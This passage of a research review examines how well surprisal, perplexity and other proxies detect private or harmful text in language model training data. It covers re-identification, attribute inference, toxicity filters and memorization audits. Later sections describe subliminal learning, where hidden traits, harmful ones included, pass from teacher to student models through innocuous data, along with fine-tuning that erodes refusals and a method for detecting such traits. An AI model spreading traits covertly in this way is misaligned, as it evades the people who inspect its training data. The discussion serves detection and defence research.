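In the paper's main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie the news. If a filter deletes Alice's messages, Bob's question about custody still reveals the divorce. If it deletes the whole conversation, Bob's message to Charlie remains, in a conversation Alice never took part in. If Bob writes "she" instead of "Alice", a search for her name won't find that message. All of these messages can consist of common words. A filter can miss even secrets with a standard format, since people sometimes spell out a social security number in words.

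Repetition doesn't make a secret less private either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for about a year before publishing anything. Brown and colleagues conclude that information doesn't stop being sensitive once a certain number of people share it. A suspect's name that hundreds of journalists had emailed to one another, like the phone number in thousands of email signatures, could therefore get a low memorization score and still be secret.

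It can also be unclear whose secret a text contains. An employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. Differential privacy can protect single records or all the records of one user, but the wife wasn't a user and had no records. Information can also stop being secret over time. The journalists' findings are now public, but their sources' names must stay secret more or less forever.

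Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. Applying that rule also requires judging context. For example, a programmer who puts a phone number on a public software page has published it, but only so that users of the software can call.

Part of the argument is out of date. In 2022, the researchers thought existing methods couldn't connect a question about custody with a divorce, but today's language models do it easily. The stronger part is that the context is often missing from the text. A file of messages may not record what Bob promised Alice, and a more capable model would still lack that information.

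### Facts that the text doesn't state

Attribute inference means deducing a private fact about someone from text that doesn't state it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, and a price of 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The post names no country, but the details point to Qatar. The writer also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the Asian Games, which suggests they are now in their twenties or early thirties.

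A surprisal filter might flag "karak", but it can't score "Qatar", because that word isn't in the post. Memorization scores and extraction tests don't help, because a model can infer the country from reading the post without having trained on it. Sánchez and Batet's rule against groups of revealing terms covers such cases in principle, but only if someone has listed the writer's country as a secret.

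Images can also reveal sensitive information. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe a trend from April 2025 in which people uploaded photographs of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the locations.

AI assistants can give away clues of this kind when they write on someone's behalf. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this with a second model that sees only the assistant's outgoing message and gets up to three guesses at a private attribute of the person the assistant represents. Restating a practical request doesn't count as correct. If the assistant asks a hotel for a refrigerator, for instance, "needs cold storage" would be wrong, but "has diabetes" might be right. A search for the word "diabetes" would not detect this kind of clue.

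### Re-identification after sanitization

If ordinary details can reveal private facts, removing names and numbers from a dataset should leave much of the privacy risk in place. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much remains.

They imagined an attacker who knows three facts about a person and has a sanitized dataset that includes that person's record. To simulate this, they had a language model split each original record into single claims, picked three at random and reworded them, since an acquaintance would rarely know the exact wording. A search program found the closest match to each claim in the sanitized data and chose the record with the most matches. A language model then compared that record with the original, claim by claim, to estimate how much of the original information remained.

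The data were real conversations with ChatGPT and patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions. The table shows how often the search found the right record and how much information the record it found still revealed. Synthetic records have no single original, so the first measure doesn't apply to them.

| Treatment of the data | Medical: right record | Medical: information left | Chats: right record | Chats: information left |
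|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 97% | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal identifiers | 79% | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Removal and paraphrase by GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 74% | 62% |
| Detecting and generalizing self-disclosures | 55% | 45% | 82% | 71% |
| Three rounds of guessing attributes and rewriting | 54% | 47% | 65% | 54% |
| Synthetic text | – | 48% | – | 17% |
| Synthetic text with weak differential privacy | – | 10% | – | 12% |

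The attack recovered 85% of the information from untouched records and 74% from records processed with the Azure tool, so the tool removed about an eighth of what the attack could find. The attacker's three facts alone accounted for 20% of the information in the medical records and 35% in the chats, so most of the 74% came from the released data.

A common measure that compares wording would not have shown this. On a scale where 1 is fully private, the Azure version of the medical data scored 0.73. But the untouched data scored 0.71, mainly because the measure couldn't match reworded facts to the right record.

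Only differential privacy stopped the attack on both datasets, but the synthetic patient descriptions it produced didn't help a model answer exam questions. The model answered 42% correctly with the descriptions and 44% without them.

The patients in the study are exam cases, not real people, and such cases probably contain few names for a tool to remove. "Right record" means that an attacker who already knew three facts from a record could find it again, not that a stranger could name the patient. Every claim counts equally toward the 74%, so a normal lung examination weighs as much as a history of drug use. The study is good evidence that removing identifiers leaves most of the content linkable, but it doesn't measure how much of that content could hurt someone.

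In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. AI agents then correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and gave 25 wrong answers. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, which let the researchers check the answers but also makes the group easier to identify than people who try to hide. The agents were also tried on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews and identified 9 of them, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

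### What 1,322 papers study

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have focused on the wrong risks. They sort privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds and count how many papers address each.

| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | a model repeats a phone number it trained on | 48.4% |
| Direct leakage of chats | a provider exposes stored conversations | 43.6% |
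| Indirect leakage of chats and context | an AI agent puts details from a user's files into a message to someone else | 2.0% |
| Attribute inference | a model deduces where a writer lives | 5.8% |
| Attribute aggregation | a search agent finds the name of someone's pet, a common security answer | 0.2% |

The first two rows add up to the paper's headline figure of 92%, but only about half of that concerns training data. Much of the rest covers encryption and ways to train or run models without collecting everyone's data in one place.

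The papers come from eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025. GPT-4.1 picked out 1,322 papers on AI privacy. The researchers checked its decisions on 50 papers from each of the three fields and found that 96% to 100% were right. GPT-4.1 then sorted the 1,322 papers into the five kinds, making two errors in a sample of 50.

At that error rate, about 53 of the 1,322 labels would be wrong. That many errors would hardly change the 92% figure, but they would outnumber the papers in the two smallest categories combined (about 26 and 3). These topics were therefore rare, but the count is too imprecise to establish exactly how rare.

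The categories also favour the headline somewhat, because the training-data category includes theft of the model itself, which needn't involve personal data, and some attacks also called "attribute inference". Ten years of papers are pooled, and for most of that time there were hardly any AI agents to study. None of the eight conferences is on human–computer interaction, a field where researchers often study what people expect of technology.

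A count of papers also can't show which incidents do the most harm. For that, Mireshghallah and Li rely on cases, such as more than 370,000 Grok chatbot conversations that became searchable online after users pressed a share button. Such cases make it plausible that memorization gets too much attention, but nobody has compared the harm from the five kinds. Mireshghallah and Li call only the verbatim repetition of pretraining data overrated, and they consider memorization during fine-tuning a real danger.

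### Borrowing the theory without the norms

Researchers who do study context often cite the theory of contextual integrity, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) object that these researchers use only the convenient parts of it. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* checks nine studies against four principles: privacy means the appropriate flow of information, norms decide which flows are appropriate, a flow has five parameters, and the norms themselves need ethical scrutiny.

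Seven of the nine studies specified all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, while the others used older ideas, such as keeping certain types of data secret. None worked from actual norms or examined whether the norms were legitimate.

Most of the studies used laws or survey answers as stand-ins for norms. A benchmark that takes its answers from a health privacy law tests knowledge of that law, but a legal act can still violate privacy, as taking a stranger's photograph on a train may. Surveys can lead to the opposite error, because people may object to a practice that is appropriate. Patients may dislike the rule that US doctors must report certain diseases, but the rule serves public health, which is part of the purpose of medicine. Under the theory, judging a new practice requires considering who gains and who loses, how it affects values such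 as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting.

Even research on context relies on proxies. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers to stop claiming that tests like those in the nine studies measure privacy as the theory defines it, though they don't call the studies worthless. Their request is fair, but their remedy, deliberation among researchers, governments and industry, would be far too slow for a developer who has to decide about millions of documents this month.

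Protective tools have a similar weakness. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into chatbots. More than three quarters proposed one method for every use, and all 11 publicly available tools the review found were general-purpose. Such tools would give the same protection to an employee summarizing confidential reports and someone polishing a casual email.

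### The reply from people who use proxies

People who use proxies can accept nearly all of this and still ask what a developer should do instead. Norms are hard to write down, and even trained people disagree about them, as the law students did over the court judgments. Having a language model judge each case is cheaper, but its judgment can depend on how the question is asked. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, asked seven models to rate information flows and found that ratings shifted when they reworded the question or reordered the answers. Those models are now old, but *Privacy Conductor* (2026) still lists sensitivity to small prompt changes as a known problem.

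*PrivacyAlign*, a 2026 study of AI agents, provides the best recent evidence on how well models judge context. It uses generated scenarios in which an agent reads files and messages and then has to write something for its user. Nearly 600 people marked whether the agents' responses leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed.

The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on leaks was 0.56. Four models from OpenAI and Google agreed with one another at 0.47, or 0.71 when they could see human annotations of other responses to the same task. The researchers also carefully labelled 60 responses themselves. The models' agreement with those labels averaged 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 with annotations of a different response, while the annotators' majority vote reached 0.62. The models were therefore somewhat worse judges than a small group of ordinary people, although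 the sample was small.

Models did worse when they had to act. GPT-5.5 leaked something in 23% of its responses, and in 14.5% when its instructions stressed privacy. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same instructions reduced leaks from 34% to 23% but raised the share of responses that left out something necessary from 11% to 16.5%. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a test agent had leaked.

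*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) points to the same weakness. In its simulated conversations, four models played people who held details such as bank account numbers. The models shared this information in every conversation with a rightful recipient, but they also disclosed it to the wrong person.

One result from *PrivacyAlign* counts against simple proxies. The researchers trained a small model in two ways. One reward checked whether listed strings appeared in the output, and the other came from a judge that could see human annotations. The share of responses that neither leaked nor left out anything necessary rose from 19% to 22% with the first reward and to 33% with the second. String matching did reduce leaks, but the model also withheld more of what the user needed. (The two versions trained on different data, which may explain part of the gap.)

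The reply is stronger when a signal that takes little compute is used only to choose which texts get a more careful judgement. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to imitate a large model's privacy ratings. On the 250 texts that Meisenbacher and colleagues had used, its agreement with the average human rating was 0.74, slightly above the large model's 0.72. Its agreement with individual people was 0.51, about the same as the agreement between two people (0.54).

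This model learned from another model's ratings, so it isn't self-supervised. It also rates a text without knowing who will receive it. A supporter of contextual integrity would say that it predicts which topics people generally find private, which doesn't answer the question about Maria's manager. Its ratings could still help a reviewer with limited time, who might want to read messages about biopsies before messages about printers.

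How much the scores help depends on what happens to the messages nobody reviews. Suppose a company has a million messages, of which 1,000 would cause a breach if it trained a model on them, and its staff can read 10,000. If they choose the 10,000 at random, they would find about 10 of the 1,000. If they read the 10,000 with the highest scores, and those include 600 of the 1,000, they can find up to 600, provided they also know who sent each message and on what terms. The other 400, perhaps including Bob's remark about the divorce, would be among the 990,000 messages that the company might now consider safe. Reading another 10,000 of those at random would turn up about four.

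## Whether the most informative text is the most harmful

If surprising text is sensitive text, a program that looks only at how predictable each detail is should mask roughly what trained people would. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) tests this by comparing five ways of choosing which details to mask with the decisions of human annotators.

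### Masking decisions in biographies and court cases

The study uses two collections of English texts. One contains the European court judgments that the law students annotated, with 1,014 for training and 127 for the final test. The other contains 553 Wikipedia biographies, including 100 for testing. In both, annotators marked personal details and then decided which to mask to conceal who the text was about. They masked about 80% of the marked words in the test biographies, but only 52% in the test judgments.

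The annotators' agreement on spans, corrected for chance, was low in both the biographies (0.44) and the judgments (0.46). It rose to 0.81 and 0.79 when measured character by character, so much of the disagreement was probably about where a detail begins and ends.

The indicator closest to the view under test uses model probabilities. The program hides a detail and reduces BERT's log-probabilities for the original tokens to five numbers (minimum, maximum, median, mean and sum). A classifier trained on the annotators' decisions uses these numbers and the type of the detail, such as person, date or code, to decide whether to mask it. Papadopoulou and colleagues tried logistic regression and an automatically tuned combination of several models as the classifier.

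Span classification uses these inputs along with the wording of the detail. Perturbation masks one detail and measures how much harder another becomes to predict. Sequence labelling fine-tunes a language model on the annotators' decisions, so it also learns from the text around each detail. Web search either checks whether searches for the detail and for the person's name return any of the same pages or counts the hits.

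| Method | Biographies: F1 | Judgments: precision | Judgments: recall | Judgments: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every marked detail | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Model probabilities, logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Model probabilities, several models | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Span classification | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Perturbation | 0.89 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
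| Sequence labelling | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Web search, shared pages | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Web search, number of hits | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

In the biographies, masking everything already scores 0.89, which leaves little room for improvement. The judgments are a harder test because about half of the marked words can stay unmasked. There, model probabilities raised F1 only from 0.69 to 0.73, while the model trained on labelled text reached 0.90. Sánchez and colleagues also tested their page-count method on biographies, where most details help to identify someone.

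Even these small gains don't come from surprisal alone. People had found the details and assigned their types before the program scored anything, and the classifier was trained on labelled decisions, although about 1% of the training set was enough. The most useful input was the type of the detail, such as "person" or "code". These types are labels of meaning, and a proxy should make such labels unnecessary. When software found the details instead of people, the probability method scored 0.84 on biographies and 0.65 on judgments, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for masking everything the software found.

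BERT's probabilities clearly separated masked from unmasked details in the biographies, but not in the judgments. The study's two precision measures give a rough idea of the difference. One counts all words equally, and the other gives more weight to words that are harder for BERT to predict. When everything is masked, the weighting raises precision from 0.80 to 0.84 in the biographies and from 0.52 to 0.56 in the judgments. So the words the annotators masked were on average about 30% more surprising than the words they left unmasked in the biographies, and about 17% more surprising in the judgments.

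Even in the judgments, masked and unmasked details of the same type differed in probability for several types. Surprisal may therefore help rank one date against another, but not a date against a job title, because a date is hard to guess whether or not it reveals anything.

Counting search hits didn't help either. The researchers found that masking terms with 100 or more hits best matched the annotators' decisions on the judgments, whereas a filter based on rarity would mask terms with few hits. This is only weak evidence against using rarity, because Google's hit counts are unreliable.

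Annotators agree so poorly on spans that no filter can match all of them, but this can't explain most of the gap between surprisal and the sequence-labelling model, which scored 0.90 on the same labels. It may explain some of the gap, because a model trained on masking decisions also learns the annotators' habits, which don't necessarily make anyone safer. The masking decisions also concern only whether details could identify someone, so none of these scores measures how well a method finds harm in general.

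### Rare but harmless, common but harmful

The table below sorts examples by how predictable they are and whether they can do harm. The numbers, from the same study, are average log-probabilities per token, so a lower number means a more surprising detail.

| | Little or no harm | Identifies or harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict | "Kingdom of Denmark" (−4.1); a typing error; a printer's serial number; faulty program code | application number "36244/06" (−3.7); the surname "Reniers" (−6.4); a password |
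| Easy to predict | "winger" (−1.5); "pain" after "chest" | "American" in a producer's biography (−0.006); a common diagnosis; "yes" to a question about addiction; fluent hate speech |

The annotators masked the application number and the surname but left "Kingdom of Denmark" and "winger". No threshold on the average log-probability can reproduce these four decisions, because "Kingdom of Denmark" is more surprising per token than the application number. The summed log-probabilities are −18.4 for the number, −12.8 for the surname and −12.4 for "Kingdom of Denmark". A threshold on the sum could reproduce all four decisions, but only if it fell in the narrow gap between −12.8 and −12.4.

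Developers often treat very surprising text as junk. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes how to train a code-completion model, discards the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity because more of them contain errors. It also discards the lowest 5%, on the grounds that the model has already mastered them.

A model can also assign low probability to harmless text because of who wrote it or whom it mentions. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) studied methods that make models less likely to produce toxic language. One method raised a model's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless text in White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless text that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". A filter that flagged text with high perplexity under the altered model would be more likely to flag a sentence because it mentioned a minority.

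Harmful facts can be easy to predict. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit on average, however important it is. Suppose a form includes the question "Have you ever been treated for addiction?" and a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%. "Yes" then has a surprisal of 1.7 bits, less than the 3.6 bits for "that" after "So long and thanks for". If a model gives "depression" a probability of 20% after "She is off work with", the diagnosis has a surprisal of only 2.3 bits.

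A filter that scores each detail separately can miss quasi-identifiers, even if surprisal perfectly matches rarity among people. Suppose a filter masks every detail above 8 bits, and a text about someone in a town of 50,000 contains three traits that each fit one resident in 64. Each trait carries 6 bits, so the filter leaves all three in. If the traits are independent, only about one person in 262,000 has all of them, so the text probably fits just one resident. Lowering the threshold to 5 bits would catch these traits, but it would also remove much ordinary text.

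### "American television producer"

Some details are easy to predict only because of other details in the text. One of the biographies describes Michael Linder as an American television producer and broadcast journalist based in Los Angeles. With the rest of the text visible, the language model RoBERTa gives "American" a log-probability of −0.006, which is a probability of more than 99%. Hiding "television producer" lowers the log-probability to −2.062, a probability of about 13%, and raises the surprisal of "American" from almost nothing to 3 bits.

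A filter that scores every detail with all the others visible will therefore leave "American" in. If it then masks "television producer", the reader still learns that Linder is American, which is now much harder to guess from the remaining words. The filter misses this because it scored "American" before masking anything. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rescoring the remaining words each time they mask a word, but their method needs a profile of every person.

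The perturbation indicator was an attempt to deal with such links, but it masked nearly everything in both collections. Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose the masking threshold by maximizing the sum of precision, recall for direct identifiers and recall for quasi-identifiers. This counts recall twice, which favours masking too much, so the results may understate how well the idea can work.

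### Who said what about whom

Government records are a good test outside personal privacy. British departments must transfer records of historical value to a public archive within twenty years. Before the public can read them, reviewers look for information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from release, such as anything likely to damage international relations.

McDonald (2019), in *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, gives the example of officials who privately express opinions about the other side in an international negotiation. The public may already know about the talks and which countries took part. The opinion may be short and use common words, such as "their minister is unreliable". A newspaper columnist could publish that sentence without much consequence, but it could damage trust between the two governments if it came from an ambassador. A reviewer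 has to consider who said what about whom, and what would happen if the public read it.

In *Using Part-of-Speech N-grams for Sensitive-Text Classification*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested the page-count method of Sánchez and colleagues on 143 government documents. Trained reviewers had marked the information supplied in confidence, which made up 4.7% of the words (10,838 of 231,893). At the method's best threshold, 7 bits, 26% of the words it flagged were sensitive, more than five times the overall rate, but it flagged only 1.2% of the sensitive words.

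The recall figure probably understates what the method can do. The two percentages together imply that it flagged only about 490 words, or three to four per document. At a threshold of 7 bits, it should flag every noun phrase that appears on fewer than about 27 million web pages, and 143 government documents surely contain many more such phrases than that. The program may have lost some phrases, perhaps those for which the search engine found no pages. Flagging more phrases would find more sensitive words, but precision would probably fall towards 4.7%, the share of sensitive words in the collection.

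A passage in McDonald's thesis illustrates a problem that better page counts wouldn't solve. Officials had turned back many passengers from ethnic minorities on a flight route, and a man called Michael then agreed to help set up a magistrate's court at the airport to deal with passengers travelling in bad faith. The reviewer marked the whole sentence about Michael's agreement as sensitive. The page-count method flagged the description of the court in that sentence, along with "ethnic minority passengers", which the reviewer had not marked. It missed Michael's agreement to help because "Michael" and "agreed" are common words, and because the method scores only noun phrases and so doesn't score what someone did.

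McDonald and colleagues got better results with a classifier trained on the reviewers' labels. It looks for sequences of parts of speech that are typical of sensitive passages, on the theory that reports of what someone said in confidence often follow a pattern such as noun, verb, pronoun. With sequences of ten parts of speech, recall was 46% and precision 99.9%. Without part-of-speech information, recall was below 5%. Sequences that long are very specific, so the classifier may partly have recognized passages that recur almost word for word in several documents. It also missed more than half of the sensitive words, which is too many when a single leaked remark can cause harm.

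### Perplexity filters and toxic text

Developers also try to keep hate speech, pornography and instructions for making weapons out of training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists perplexity among the common ways to detect harmful content, but adds that few studies have examined the effects of such filters.

A popular version trains a small language model on good-quality text, such as Wikipedia, and removes web pages with high perplexity under that model. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested it on 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that many developers use for training. They divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity and measured the share of sexual and hateful pages in each. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of such pages that a developer would remove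 by deleting the highest-perplexity third. Deleting a random third would remove 33% of them.

| What the detector found | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third | Removed by deleting the highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| Hate speech, HateSonar classifier | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
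| Hate speech, DELIMIT classifier | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

Perplexity works well against the most explicit sexual pages and hardly at all against hate speech, probably because many pornographic pages consist of keywords and fragments that look nothing like an encyclopedia, while a racist conspiracy theory can be grammatical and well organized. The exact percentages are uncertain because the detectors make mistakes and often flagged different pages. But perplexity doesn't appear to find most of the hate speech by any of the three measures used for it.

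Some hate speech is generated in a way that makes it easy to predict. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a dataset of machine-generated sentences for testing whether detectors can recognize implicit hate speech. Its generation method produced text with up to five times lower perplexity than ordinary sampling. Language models predict machine-written text easily, so this isn't evidence about hateful text written by people. But it does mean that propaganda written with a language model will probably get past a perplexity filter.

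*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on quality-filtered text generated more toxic language, whereas removing toxic text reduced it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied both kinds of filter to web text that mentioned known people. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of it, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Not all quality filters use perplexity, but they are all meant to keep text that resembles a trusted source, and that text may still be toxic.

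Some developers filter harmful content and noise separately. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic language model, used one tool to find offensive and adult content. It then removed remaining noise, such as advertising, by deleting the 5% of text with the highest perplexity.

### Teaching the reference model what harm looks like

Perplexity can find harmful text if the reference model was trained on harmful text. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained a small language model on 23,702 web pages already labeled "adult". They reversed the usual rule and flagged pages with low perplexity, since those resembled the adult pages.

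On test data, this method had an F1 score of up to 0.99. The test was fairly easy because the harmless examples came from sources such as Wikipedia and the Enron emails, so the model may have partly learned to tell web pages from other text. On a gigabyte of ordinary web text, the method flagged between 0.5% and 1% of documents, while classifiers trained on hateful tweets flagged 75–79%, a rate the researchers considered unrealistic.

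Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a similar idea on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Memorization scores use the same comparison, but here it measures resemblance to known harmful text. Both methods need someone to choose the harmful examples first, so they aren't label-free.

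Of the six methods that Chen and colleagues compared, the most accurate was a large model that judged documents against written rules, with an F1 score of 0.96. A small classifier trained on labelled examples came second with 0.94. These scores are for synthetic documents and did not fully carry over to real training data. Adding the large model as a second check stopped the filter from reducing dangerous knowledge, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier alone. Filtering with it reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, without a significant loss of other abilities.

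EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* also searches by meaning. Its filter first checks each document for about 6,000 terms typical of hazardous biology and sends any document with at least two of them to a classifier. This first check takes very little computing power, and about 90% of documents pass it without needing the classifier. A rare-word filter could find some of the same terms, but it would also find the names of thousands of harmless species.

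### Harmful data that looks ordinary

A careful reader could recognize the harmful text in all these cases, but some harmless-looking data also makes a model behave worse. For example, fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions and answers can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples but usually miss the harmless-looking ones.

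The most harmful examples may be very regular. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites research that found the worst effects from texts with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Nobody appears to have compared the surprisal of these examples with that of others, but a surprisal filter probably wouldn't flag numbered lists.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for training examples that lead to unsafe behaviour. For each example, it calculates the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights, and checks whether the change points in the same direction as the changes from training on unsafe behaviour. This helps explain an earlier finding that models fine-tuned on code with security flaws also begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The gradients of the flawed code were similar to those of the unrelated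 harmful behaviour, with an AUROC of up to 0.865. The method also flagged failed attempts to use software tools and very direct answers. It needs examples of unsafe behaviour for comparison, so a person still has to decide what counts as harm.

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, although the training data never mentions them. Harmful traits can also transfer this way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) calls the patterns in such data invisible to human inspection. Surprisal is unlikely to help detect them, because arbitrary numbers are hard to predict whether or not the teacher has the trait.

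Ordinary sentences can transmit a preference as well. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that student models picked up a teacher model's bias from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and that a keyword search couldn't detect it. The bias transferred even when the text's meaning opposed it.

It is unclear how dangerous this is in practice. The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher, and some studies found that the trait disappeared when the student received different instructions in training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning. But the effect has also appeared in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose procedure isn't public.

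Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way to detect these traits without knowing them in advance. They have one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. The skills that the model learns vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change its weights in nearly the same way every time. The researchers estimate the direction of that change as

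$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and *S* describes how much the changes differ between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of *S* reduces the directions in which the datasets disagree and leaves the ones they share.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method recovered the teacher's favourite animals without any labels. Removing the direction from the weights suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks. The method needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and the tests covered only animal preferences. It also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. Someone then has to interpret the direction by strengthening it, reading what the model writes, and deciding whether the change is harmful or harmless, such as a fondness for owls.

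## Whether memorized text is sensitive and whether it leaks

A high memorization score indicates a privacy problem only if the text could harm someone and appears in the output when people use the model. A model might reproduce a thousand software licences without harming anyone, or store a patient's diagnosis but never output it.

### What memorized strings contain

Pythia-1B is a one-billion-parameter language model trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, research papers and code. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) examined strings that an earlier study had found the model could reproduce from their beginnings. They found no sensitive personal information in them. Some of the strings follow an obvious pattern, such as consecutive dates or a repeated phrase. The rest are text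 that appears all over the internet, including licences, Bible verses and snippets of code.

Ghosh and colleagues also gave 10,000 of the strings to OLMo-1B, a model of the same size trained on a different dataset. It reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and it matched or beat Pythia on 38.5%. They conclude that most of the strings are predictable from context, so tests that only check whether a model can reproduce a text overstate the privacy risk.

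Their point about content is more convincing than their point about predictability. One of their examples is a line of web code that includes a cryptographic hash, a long run of characters that looks random. Both models completed it perfectly. Nobody can guess a hash from context, so both models must have memorized it, presumably because web developers paste the same line into many pages. Comparison with the reference model therefore failed to reveal the memorization in this case. On the other 61.5% of the strings, Pythia did better than OLMo, which would be expected if Pythia had memorized at least some of them.

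Another example is a licence header with a programmer's name and email address, which the paper labels only as a common licence. The programmer chose to publish the address, so repeating it probably does little harm, but it is still a direct identifier. The paper also describes typical strings and doesn't count how many contain personal details, so a few exceptions among thousands would be easy to miss.

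### What model developers report

Google's reports on its own models come closer to counting sensitive memorized text. The testers run the discoverable extraction test on passages from all parts of the training data, using 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation. Outputs that differ from the original by no more than 10% count as approximately memorized. They then run the memorized outputs through Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, which searches for many types of personal data, such as names and email addresses, and grades each finding by severity.

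*Gemma* (2024), the report on Google's first Gemma models, found some memorized personal data in the two lower severity grades and none in the highest. *Gemma 2* (2024) also found none in the highest grade, and found that lower-severity personal data made up 0.00026% of memorized data. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) found no personal information of any grade. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization figures and says only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation and to remove certain personal information.

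The Gemma 2 percentage is oddly low for a share of memorized outputs. At that rate, a single case would require about 385,000 memorized outputs, but Google's test of a later model used only about a million samples in total. Unless the Gemma 2 test was far larger, the percentage may be a share of all the model's outputs, which would mean two or three cases in a million.

The zeros are only partly reassuring. The screening program ignores context and raises many false alarms, so it should overestimate the amount of personal data of the types it detects. But it should then have flagged some licence headers and Bible verses, which are full of names. That it flagged nothing suggests there were few memorized outputs to screen. Even if none of 500 memorized outputs were personal, the true share could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Google had also removed some personal information before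 training, which partly explains the result. And because the program looks for particular types of data, it would probably miss a message about someone's divorce.

### Searching the same data for personal details

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) first looked for personal details in the Pile and then tested how many of them the Pythia models could reproduce.

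Their detector combines search patterns with rules. For phone numbers, for example, it checks that the area code exists and drops placeholders such as 123-456-7890. They checked 250 detections of each of four types by hand and found 483 genuine items. Then they prompted six models with up to 80 tokens from before each item and recorded whether greedy decoding produced the item exactly. The table shows three of the models. The number of items of each type and the total for the 1-billion-parameter model are calculated from the published percentages.

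| Type | Items | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 483 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 13.6% |

The phone number rates for the largest model are based on only six numbers, two of one type and four of the other. The email address rates are more reliable. They also matter more, because the Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, compared with about 300,000 of phone numbers.

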